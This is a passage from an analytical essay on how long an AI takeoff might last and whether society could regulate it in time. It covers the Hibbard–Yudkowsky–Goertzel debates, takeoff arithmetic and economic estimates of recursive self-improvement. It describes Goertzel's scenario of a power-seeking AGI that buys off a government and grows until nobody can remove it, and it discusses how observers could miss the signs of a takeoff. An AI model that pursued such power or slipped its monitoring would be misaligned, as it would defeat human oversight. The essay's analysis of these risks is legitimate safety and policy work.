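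Only chips made after the law passed would contain detectors, so outlaws could keep using older ones and the scheme would need years to take full effect. Yet Hibbard expected no serious drive to regulate until people were alarmed. The delay would hardly matter if society then had decades to react, because the old chips would become obsolete, but the detectors would be nearly useless if it had only one year.

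He acknowledged that no regulation could cover every contingency, and that a fast-growing AI might frighten governments into a "national security war over AI". He had already said in his message of 26 May that regulation could not guarantee a safe singularity.

Yudkowsky's reply about smiling mannequins concerned the AI's goal, so it would apply however long the takeoff lasted. Hibbard answered on 30 May that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world, which would connect human happiness with family life, friends, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice mattered to him, but his model of the world never led him to consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. This shows that a mind with a simple value can behave well, but Hibbard's is a human mind with many other values. Yudkowsky said that if he were given to passing regulations,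 he would prohibit Hibbard's kind of design as "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that prohibiting reinforcement learning (learning from reward) would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence. Each man thought the other's safety rule would be a disaster, so even a legislature with twenty years to act would have had to choose between them.

### The argument after 2003

Hibbard returned to the question of timing in the 2005 paper, where he credited Goertzel with raising it. He repeated his earlier concession but put more emphasis on the people in charge. If the interval was very short, those who controlled the machines might control the world before an informed public could form a policy. He still thought that the learning a superintelligence needed would be slow and hard to conceal, but he now wanted people to treat the creation of a public movement "with urgency", which would give society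 a head start that his 2003 plan lacked.

In May 2006 Hibbard turned the timing argument against SIAI. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, he complained that a forthcoming conference had no speaker in favour of regulation (Hibbard, 2006). He then sent the organisers *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006), asking who would enforce the particular design Yudkowsky wanted AI to follow, given his contempt for regulation. The only alternative Hibbard could see was that SIAI meant to build AI first and have it take over the world before governments had time to react, which he considered very unlikely. The question was fair, because in a slow takeoff with many developers, a small nonprofit would have no obvious way to make the others use its design.

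In *Open Source AI*, a 2008 workshop paper, Hibbard replied to people who feared a hard takeoff. He expected AI to progress gradually to human level, so the public would have plenty of time to get to know less capable AI through voice interfaces and household robots. Real political debate would start before the first human-level machine, and years or decades of learning might still follow. He also wrote that many politicians already knew about the coming singularity but kept quiet for fear of alienating voters. If he was right, politicians' awareness alone does not produce an early response.

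In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), Hibbard told Luke Muehlhauser, then SIAI's executive director, that slowing work on AI capabilities to gain time would be impossible because businesses, investors, politicians, armies and medical researchers all wanted the results. Muehlhauser thought it would be very difficult but possible. He argued that a few people did the most promising work and that changing their minds might delay key insights by years or decades. He was less hopeful about educating the public, since history suggested that people might not make wise decisions with such complex information. Hibbard pointed to successes in the environmental, consumer safety, civil rights and arms control movements.

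By then Hibbard considered the political problems harder than the technical ones, and he later became less confident about regulators. In 2003 he had said that regulators would understand AI designs because the designers would have to satisfy them. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) imagined a corporation whose AI talks to everyone and learns a model of society too complex for any human to understand. Its chief executive just tells the AI to maximise profits. Because the AI learns the model itself, engineers cannot build in the detailed safeguards that they put into a self-driving car. An inspector would understand the model no better than the chief executive does, so Hibbard wanted developers to test such systems in simulation and publish the results.

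Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, went further and called AI "an ideal candidate for regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control its regulators. He now put more weight on open-source code and public outrage at secret projects. Later that year, *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) added that the government should try to detect and analyse all powerful AI systems, as it does with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

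In the March 2016 article he also gave new reasons to doubt a fast takeoff. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing power that only a few institutions could afford, and he expected the winner of the race to be using that power fairly efficiently already. That would leave little room for explosive growth in either computing power or efficiency. Knowledge would also grow slowly, because it requires interaction with the world. And if mammal brains are a guide, larger networks need more connections per neuron, so they get harder to expand as they get bigger.

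The point about efficiency is the weakest of these, because a system can be more efficient than its rivals and still have a lot of room to improve, which a self-improving AI would exploit. The point about computing power is stronger, because an AI that already uses most of the computing power its owner can afford must wait for somebody to build more.

### What has aged well and what has not

Hibbard correctly predicted in 2003 who would own the most powerful AI and roughly what its computers would cost. By 2026 a handful of large companies were building the leading models in data centres that cost billions of dollars. This makes his kind of regulation more practical, because inspectors have only a few large sites to watch, and governments now restrict sales of the most advanced chips. However, it does not give society more time to react. He was also right that people would talk to AI in ordinary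 language before it surpassed them, but that does not settle whether they then reacted as he forecast.

Later evidence has weakened his claim about grounding. In the 2014 book, Hibbard called the success of IBM's Watson remarkable. Watson had beaten the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, although it related language only to other language and had no physical skills. Hibbard still expected a system with a full human vocabulary to need sight, touch and action as well. Since then, language models that learned mainly from text have written software and proved new theorems without directly experiencing the things the text describes. One could reply that the text records the experience of people who have, or that models trained on images have some grounding of their own. Either way, developers built very capable AI without first solving the problem as he described it.

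That error mainly affects Hibbard's forecast of when intelligent machines would arrive. It doesn't affect his point about unforeseen technical problems, but it somewhat weakens his argument from experience. If a machine can absorb in months what millions of people have written over centuries, it can skip much of the slow education that Hibbard thought would give society time to react. It would still have to learn in real time whatever nobody has written down, including the results of experiments nobody has run.

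## The case for a takeoff lasting a few years

Ben Goertzel came to expect a takeoff of a few years, longer than the months Voss predicted and shorter than the decades Hibbard thought possible. It is hardest to judge whether society could respond in time to a takeoff of this length. Nobody could respond to one that lasted an hour, and most governments could respond several times to one that lasted forty years. In three years, people would see what was happening and could do something about it, but they might not have time to pass and enforce a law, let alone a treaty.

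### How the forecast developed

In May 2002, a year before the argument with Hibbard, Goertzel (2002) called a hard takeoff plausible in an essay on the morality of AI. He used the term for any takeoff in which an AGI makes itself more intelligent by rewriting its own code, so "hard" described the cause of the takeoff more than its speed. He reported that believers' guesses about its length ranged from minutes or hours to years.

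Goertzel wrote that, in theory, this kind of self-modification should make intelligence grow exponentially, but that nobody could estimate the exponent and growth might run into unforeseen limits. The length of the takeoff depends almost entirely on that exponent. A thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings, which is ten hours if each doubling takes an hour and five years if each takes six months. Goertzel also mentioned that the inertia of human systems might slow the takeoff, but thought it would stop mattering once AGIs did most of the research.

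A year later, in the message of 23 May 2003 that Hibbard quoted, he forecast a semi-hard takeoff but did not say how long it would last or why it reassured him so little.

In 2014 Goertzel expected an AGI to need "a few years" to go from slightly below human intelligence to far above it. *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015) reviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name and agreed with Bostrom that the change would more likely take years than decades. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a singularity in 2045, but Goertzel thought the gap would be "significantly less than 16 years".

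*Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, lists his three categories of takeoff: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). Goertzel's and Voss's forecasts both count as moderate, although a government might find three years very different from three months. Goertzel's figures are judgements, like everyone else's in this debate. In 2002 he said that nobody could estimate the growth rate, and he did not base his later figures on such an estimate.

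### A three-year takeoff, year by year

The dates in this example are invented. At the start of year one, a single company has an AI that can do the work of a skilled AI researcher. Most people recognise the danger twelve months later. After thirty months human action no longer matters, and after thirty-six the AI is superintelligent. That leaves eighteen months to act, half the length of the takeoff.

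In the first year, nearly everyone who can act works at the company or does business with it. Its engineers watch the AI take over their jobs. Managers can slow the work down, limit what the AI has access to or tell the government, and if they do none of this, an employee can go to the press. Suppliers of chips, electricity and computing time can refuse to sell. Officials can ask questions and use any inspection powers they already have. Few legislators do anything, because only specialists are worried.

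By the start of the second year, alarm is widespread and heads of government can now act. They can call each other and order agencies to apply existing law. Two governments that trusted each other might agree within weeks to halt the largest projects, without waiting for a treaty. A legislature could hold hearings in the spring and pass a short emergency law by December, although a court might suspend it. Meanwhile, the AI brings in a great deal of money, and the banks, hospitals and armies that have started using it are lobbying to keep it.

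In the first half of year three, officials can still switch off data centres, though this would also shut down everything that runs on them. They can also enforce the emergency law if they have found inspectors who understand the AI, most of whom would have to come from AI companies. By July it is too late to do either, and diplomats who opened treaty talks in year two may still be arguing over verification.

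Suppose an ordinary law takes three years from first proposal to enforcement. Lawmakers who start at the general alarm finish in month 48, eighteen months too late. To finish on time, they would have to start six months before the takeoff begins. An emergency law that takes one year is in force by month 24, with six months to spare. Whether the law takes one year or three therefore decides the outcome in this takeoff, though it would make no difference in one lasting an hour or forty years.

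The result also depends on when people become alarmed, and exponential growth could delay their alarm. If the AI's ability doubles every three months, it grows about 4,000-fold over the three years, but after two years it is still at a sixteenth of its final level. If people become alarmed only then, the window shrinks to six months, and even the law that takes one year comes six months too late.

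### Deciding before the takeoff

Goertzel's own proposals called for doing most of the work before the takeoff. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) used "transcension" to mean a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind, which could happen even if technology advanced at a steady pace. He thought a rapid transcension was extremely likely, but wanted a plan that would work at any speed.

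The plan begins with research on AI of less than human ability, to learn how self-modifying systems behave. Researchers then present their findings to the public and run an education programme, so that as many informed people as possible can give their views. If the dangers look acceptable, developers build AGIs as fast as they can and teach them ethics. If the dangers look too great, they instead build what Goertzel called a "Singularity Steward" or "AI Big Brother", and in either case the last step is to hope for the best.

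The Steward would be an AI somewhat smarter than people, with stable goals and no drive to improve itself. It would search surveillance data for anyone developing dangerous technology and stop them. Selected scientists would continue their research very slowly alongside it and would move towards a transcension only if the Steward and the vast majority of humanity agreed.

The Steward would give society more time to respond, perhaps generations, whereas most proposals for regulation try to fit the response into the time the technology allows. But somebody would first have to build an AI more capable than people without setting off the takeoff it was meant to prevent, and then give it power over everyone else. Goertzel thought a power bloc would most likely build the Steward to serve its own interests. He hoped instead for a well-meaning small group, such as an international team of scientists,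 or for a broad reform of world politics.

He was also vague about who would make the plan's central choice. He was "not so sure" that Hibbard's American-style democratic process was best, but he opposed leaving the choice to one person or a tiny research team, and he left the alternatives for another essay. He ruled out launching a transcension against most people's will, preferring to persuade them that the risk was worth taking. Changing the minds of most of humanity could easily take longer than passing a law, so his plan needs a head start at least as much as Hibbard's.

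In October 2010 Goertzel defended a similar sequence in a blog post that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies republished. Researchers would build and study early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers. Humanity would then decide together whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny", a later version of the Steward. He was replying to supporters of SIAI, who feared that one of these early systems would take off while people were still studying it.

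He answered that a hard takeoff was possible but that he could not confidently estimate the odds. He thought one very unlikely until some AGI had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent person, and he expected the path to that level to be "somewhat gradual". If he was right, people would get an unmistakable warning before the most dangerous stage began, and a government that acted on it could have its head start.

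But later in the same post, he wrote that the human race "is not going to voluntarily halt technological progress". People would give up less by pausing only AGI than by halting all technological progress, but he did not explain why they would agree to the pause.

### Noticing it and stopping it

Goertzel described the semi-hard takeoff most fully in *Semihard Takeoff* (2014), another blog post. He first argued that a takeoff lasting about five minutes was unlikely, because somebody watching an AGI of less than human intelligence would probably notice if it ordered a lot of new hardware, behaved strangely on the network or used memory in very unfamiliar patterns. He thought a takeoff of a few years, in which people and institutions took part, was more likely. This gave human institutions a central role in the process, whereas in 2002 he had expected human inertia to stop being a factor.

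Goertzel illustrated this with a human-level AGI that seeks power. Trying to seize the world immediately would be too risky, so it makes a fortune trading futures and buys off the leaders of Azerbaijan. It pays and educates people there to work for it, and keeps improving itself. The country has acquired nuclear weapons but attacks nobody. Goertzel doubted that the United States would risk a world war to punish a peaceful country "for being smart and getting rich".

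He thought an early AGI would probably not have to scheme, because governments and companies would push hard to use it for the money and the prestige. With their help, it would grow more capable until nobody could get rid of it. He saw no way to prevent a semi-hard takeoff short of a worldwide anti-AI dictatorship or a war that destroyed modern society. He also didn't want to prevent one, since he expected superhuman AGIs to do more good than harm on average.

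This may explain why a semi-hard takeoff did not reassure him. The people in the Azerbaijan story have years to act and can see most of what is going on, but acting never seems worth what they would have to give up. The story also suggests that the chance to act could end well before superintelligence arrives, once too many people depend on the AI to do without it. In the three-year example that might happen during year two, leaving almost no time to act after the general alarm.

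The same post gives a more hopeful reason to value those years. While an AGI is near human level, it needs people's cooperation, and Goertzel thought the most likely danger at that stage was selfish or malicious people using it against others. Governments already have laws and police to deal with such people, so part of the response would not have to wait for new legislation.

He was less hopeful about controlling AI itself. In the 2015 review he wrote that regulating nuclear weapons already strained the world's political system, even though they need special materials and expensive machinery and have no obvious commercial use. He thought AGI would be much harder to regulate. The leading AI models now run in data centres that cost billions of dollars, so the need for expensive machinery no longer distinguishes nuclear weapons much from AI, but the difference in commercial value is larger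 than ever.

### Objections from both sides

People who expect a faster takeoff doubt that a takeoff would happen to last a few years. In a later blog post, *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky returned to his 1998 argument that steady self-improvement needs an unlikely balance. He wrote that a soft takeoff would happen only if further improvements became harder to find at exactly the right rate.

A commenter objected that someone who cannot predict the growth quantitatively cannot claim that it might take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky replied that one can judge a keyhole to be small without being able to plot the exact path of whatever must go through it. That is a fair answer, but whether a slower takeoff requires such precise conditions depends on what limits the growth. If an AI improves only by thinking about its own code, a slower takeoff does seem to require a delicate balance.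 If it also has to raise money, wait for chips and persuade people to help, as in Goertzel's 2014 account, those delays could stretch a takeoff to years without that balance.

Goertzel's point about observers is easier to attack. A reader of the 2014 post pointed out that AI systems often run for months, that researchers go home to sleep, and that a slightly odd line on a memory chart could mean anything. Automatic monitoring could cover the nights. But the reader also said that nobody will shut the system down if the people in charge want the takeoff to happen. Monitoring doesn't solve that problem, which is as serious in a three-year takeoff as in a five-minute one.

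Hibbard supported his longer forecast with the design researcher Donald Norman's view that people overestimate how much technology will change in the short term and underestimate its long-term effects. Norman's view is a good reason to distrust early dates for the first AGI, and Voss's failed forecast fits it. It is less useful for predicting the takeoff itself, because it describes technologies that people developed at human speed. Goertzel had already argued in a 2002 essay that human inertia might not hold back progress once AGIs were responsible for most of it.

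Robin Hanson disagreed with both camps about where the growth would happen. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, a response to the 2010 post, he doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. But he thought the whole world economy would likely suddenly start growing much faster, largely because of machine intelligence.

The first year of the example would then involve hundreds of firms with rising profits rather than one company with a secret. The public would probably notice earlier, but no small group of managers could stop the process. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the same trade-off for gradual takeoffs in general. People would have time to test AIs slightly below human level and involve governments, but events would be as muddled and hard to control as they usually are.

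## What makes AI progress speed up or slow down

Goertzel thought in 2002 that nobody could estimate the exponent in AI's growth. Economists and AI researchers have since tried, and their estimates range from values at which progress keeps accelerating to values at which it fades.

### The doubling arithmetic

Let A stand for AI capability, and suppose that AI does all the research that improves AI. A simple model is

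dA/dt = c × A^(1+p).

The left side is the speed at which capability rises, and c is a constant that sets the starting pace. Better AI raises p by making researchers better or more numerous, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, as the easy ones run out, lowers it. Bostrom's formula, as *Superintelligence 6* gives it, has the same components. It divides the effort going into making a system smarter by how hard that is to do.

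Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^p. Each time A doubles, this rate is multiplied by 2^p, so the next doubling takes 2^(−p) times as long as the one before. The table shows ten doublings, a 1,024-fold increase in capability, assuming the first takes six months.

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | p | All ten doublings | Last five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
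| 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 11 days |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 27 months | 7 months |
| 1 | 0 | 60 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | −0.26 | 156 months | 111 months |

The total ranges from one year to thirteen. The last column matters more for society's response. If people become alarmed after five doublings, when capability is 32 times its starting level, they have eleven days left in the top row and more than nine years in the bottom one.

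It would also be hard to tell early on which row the world was in. The second doubling takes 4.8 months at a ratio of 0.8 and six months at a ratio of 1. Telling them apart would require measuring AI capability precisely enough to notice a difference of five weeks.

The same progress can give different values of p on different scales, and doubling A does not mean doubling real-world power. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings have risen at a fairly steady rate, which looks like linear growth. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and on that measure the programs have improved exponentially.

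Most recent models avoid the problem by letting A stand for efficiency, meaning how little computing power an AI needs to reach a given standard. Efficiency is easier to measure but further from what people worry about. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that training efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, judged by the cost of matching GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. Those nearly ten doublings, along with far more computing power, helped produce today's AI, but not superintelligence. An efficiency gain can also mean more AI workers of the same quality. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

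### One project or many

Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could gain much by improving itself. He and Yudkowsky debated this in a series of late-2008 blog posts, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson pointed out that people have always used tools to improve other tools. Sometimes a set of tools improves together especially quickly, but these bursts usually run out. He counted at most three such bursts in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

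Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to improve its own tools in private until it can emerge and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help to build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public a mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. The team was years ahead of everyone else, but its tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving those tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought the gains were limited because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

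Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. He put most weight on "recursivity", his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates how weak such loops usually are. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. This saves them 0.05% of their time, so Google makes its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. An AI that did the research itself would speed up its next improvement far more. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

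AI companies now use their own product to write most of their code. This is a much tighter feedback loop than Engelbart's, so his failure is weaker evidence than it was in 2008. Hanson's views on competition have held up better. He listed information leaks and shared standards among the conditions that keep competitors close together, and he thought such conditions explained why farming and industry spread more evenly than earlier innovations. Several companies now build models of similar ability, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months.

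The advantage of a four-month lead depends on p. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always 1.6 times as capable as a rival four months behind. In the top row of the table, that rival has only tripled its starting capability when the leader finishes its tenth doubling, so the leader is more than 300 times as capable. Leaks would therefore keep competitors level only if growth did not accelerate too sharply. Hanson's objection is also a stronger argument against a takeover by one machine than for society having more time to act, since a whole industry advancing together could still move faster than a legislature.

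### Returns on cognitive investment

Five years later, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast the dispute as a question of how much additional mental work an AI gains by investing its existing mental work in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. It dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's team brought k to 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerge late. If they had all emerged immediately, the same k would have doubled the count every tenth of a second. The example shows that the speed of a feedback process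 depends on how long each round takes as well as on how much it returns, though Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent.

He then described three possible worlds:

- **k below 1.** Most interesting computing problems need exponentially more work for each steady gain, so an AI that reinvests its work soon stops improving. Even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only a little more than one.
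- **k slightly above 1.** AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would come to double every month to every year. People would have some chance to react.
- **k far above 1.** One AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals much more hardware, and improves enormously before anyone needs to build a new chip factory.

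Yudkowsky argued for the third. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more effort. People then invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to increase its own size and speed, so he expected its growth to be far steeper than humanity's.

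The second argument is the better one, because it rests on something that AI could do and people never could. The evolutionary evidence covers only the range from apes to humans, whereas a takeoff would happen above that range. Yudkowsky himself called his summary of that evidence "incredibly oversimplified". Even if both arguments are right, they are only reasons to expect p to be above zero. We can't use them to estimate the size of the returns, or to determine whether ten doublings would take 12 months or 27.

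### Measuring the takeoff by world output

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth rather than measured intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. So a "slow" takeoff by this definition could still be over in several years, like Goertzel's semi-hard one, and would be much faster than anything Hibbard expected.

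Christiano expected a slow takeoff because someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. The slightly worse AI would already transform the economy, so the world would have been in obvious upheaval for years by the time the most powerful systems arrived.

A counterexample to gradual progress is that humans differ only slightly from chimpanzees but have had a vastly greater effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers do try to make AI useful. He therefore expected AI's usefulness to rise more evenly.

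Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that he expected world output to grow at about 5% a year until a superintelligence abruptly ended the world. He argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology might have less than 10% of the impact, just as other apes are closely related to humans but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also thought regulation would keep much useful AI out of the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval and manufacture take most of the time. He repeated his argument against Hibbard's draft law that a dangerous AI might give no warning until it was ready to act.

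Evidence since then supports Yudkowsky about economic output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI progressed very rapidly in those years, so anyone who waits for a four-year doubling of world output before acting might wait too long. But AI has also improved through a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, which is closer to what Christiano expected. People have had plenty of warning signs, though few have appeared in economic statistics.

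### Estimates of the returns to research

Recent research has focused on a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving software while using roughly the computers its developers already have. Developers can use better software almost at once, while new chips may require years of construction and manufacturing, so if society has very little time to act, software is the most likely reason.

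The standard equation comes from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort adds to discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and research effort rises in proportion to A, then p equals λ − β. Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, or equivalently, if p is above zero.

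In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more researchers because new ideas have become harder to find. AI could be an exception because each improvement in software also increases the supply of researchers.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that r might well be high enough for an explosion. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added three unknowns: how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, how far software can improve, and how much AI researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Both papers rely heavily on one set of estimates from 2024, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also treats runaway software growth as plausible but calls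 the evidence inconclusive.

Ho and Whitfill made new estimates of r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

Chan and colleagues used these values to calculate a timetable. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so p is 0.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assumed the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the current pace. After 17 months, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks.

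A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, whereas economists usually assume the increase is less than double, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same delays the tenfold speed-up by only about six months, from 17 months to 23. The assumed starting pace may also be too slow. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. A workforce of that size might speed up progress immediately, before any of the doublings.

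The uncertainty in r is a bigger problem. For language models, the 90% range runs from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. For the other two fields, the ranges start at 0.73 and 0.38, so they include values at which progress fades.

Counting papers is also a crude way to measure effort. Language models borrow ideas from computer vision, for instance, and a count of language papers misses that work. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power. This method gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

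Estimates of r based on historical data may be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from bigger computers, and the true r would then be lower. But most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run. They may also undervalue the quality of researchers, since a huge number of mediocre ones might not replace one genius.

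Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By their calculation, progress accelerates by itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points after February 2025, and its engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which comes to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is an overestimate. If productivity only doubled, the figure is about 4%.

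They conclude that the loop is too weak for now but getting stronger. This depends on their assumption that software efficiency triples every year. They also list a newer estimate of a tenfold annual gain. If that is right and research effort grew no faster than they assumed, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. Nobody outside the companies has the spending figures needed to settle this.

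### Whether computers hold the research back

All the estimates of r above 1 assume that more AI researchers can keep making progress on the same computers. But AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a million of them sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting.

As a simple allowance for this, Ho and Whitfill guessed that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of AI research spending, and assumed that each input contributes in proportion to its share. If only labour, the other third, can grow, r falls to a third of its former value, which puts all their estimates below 1.

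With Chan and colleagues' average values, nine doublings take 17 months. Making the same allowance, by dividing λ by three, lengthens that to more than 23 years if computing power stays fixed. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. Progress would therefore slow much less, though its pace would depend on how quickly companies could build chip factories and data centres.

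*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses company data to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computers by choosing and designing experiments better, and an explosion requires only that λ be greater than β. If σ is below 1, computing power limits research however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require software improvements to make further ones so much easier to find that a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

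One study used figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time. If companies responded by buying much more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, well above 1.

A second version counted experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even as computing power got cheaper. This version estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

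The second result is less informative than it looks, because Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research. They assumed it was always one-third of what the company used for training, an estimate they admit "could be badly wrong". This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so the data cannot show whether companies change that number when prices change. The idea behind the result is still reasonable, because some methods work in small models and fail in large ones. But the statistical evidence for a hard limit is weak, as is the evidence against one, which is a σ of 2.58 from four companies.

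Progress might be very fast even if it has a real limit. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a formula with a σ of about 0.83, which is low enough to rule out an explosion. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still speed up software progress about 30-fold. At that pace, ten doublings that would otherwise take five years would take two months, as long as ideas do not get harder to find. No legislature could keep up with this, although an economist would not call it an explosion because growth has a ceiling.

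Computing power may also limit how much new algorithms help. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs but only small gains in small ones. If most software advances are like this, AI researchers could invent excellent algorithms and still have to wait for computers large enough to make use of them. A possible reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because their employers kept buying larger computers. Researchers with a fixed supply of computing power might look for different methods.

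### Tasks and delays that AI cannot skip

AI might also be unable to do some parts of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks that all contribute to the result, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency lets AI produce more on the tasks it can already do, while greater capability shrinks the share it cannot do. Efficiency alone soon stops helping. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. The model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, which could also slow research.

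Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven progress of this kind to produce "growth spurts". AI is best at problems where it can easily check an answer, such as making a piece of code run faster. If the code already runs at half its maximum speed, AI can at most double that speed. Progress would be fast for a while and then slow to the pace of whatever AI had not learned to improve. They also think AI progress may speed up in mathematics and programming well before it does in messier kinds of work. This would give society more time to respond in some fields than in others.

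Each round of improvement also takes time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, researchers running on the faster machines would need only one year for the next, then six months, and so on. Computers would become infinitely fast after four years. This is the same pattern as the top row of the table, except that the first doubling takes longer.

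Ord shows that such runaway growth requires successive rounds to shrink towards zero length. If every round takes at least some fixed time, capability cannot become infinite by any given date, however much each round adds. Ord expects growth to accelerate while the rounds get shorter, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off.

A minimum length for each round would keep capability from becoming infinite, which no one believed would really happen, but it would also lengthen the window for action. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose that each doubling needs one training run, and that no run can take less than three months. Ten doublings then take 33 months instead of 12 at a ratio of 0.5, and 36 months instead of 27 at a ratio of 0.8, so the value of p, which nobody knows, hardly matters. The last five doublings take 15 months in both cases,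 instead of eleven days at a ratio of 0.5 and seven months at 0.8.

Fifteen months might be enough time to pass an emergency law. But developers can improve a model repeatedly after its main training run, without waiting for another. More efficient training would also shorten the runs, and a single run could bring several doublings. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much progress these methods could bring.

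## How fast AI is speeding up its own research

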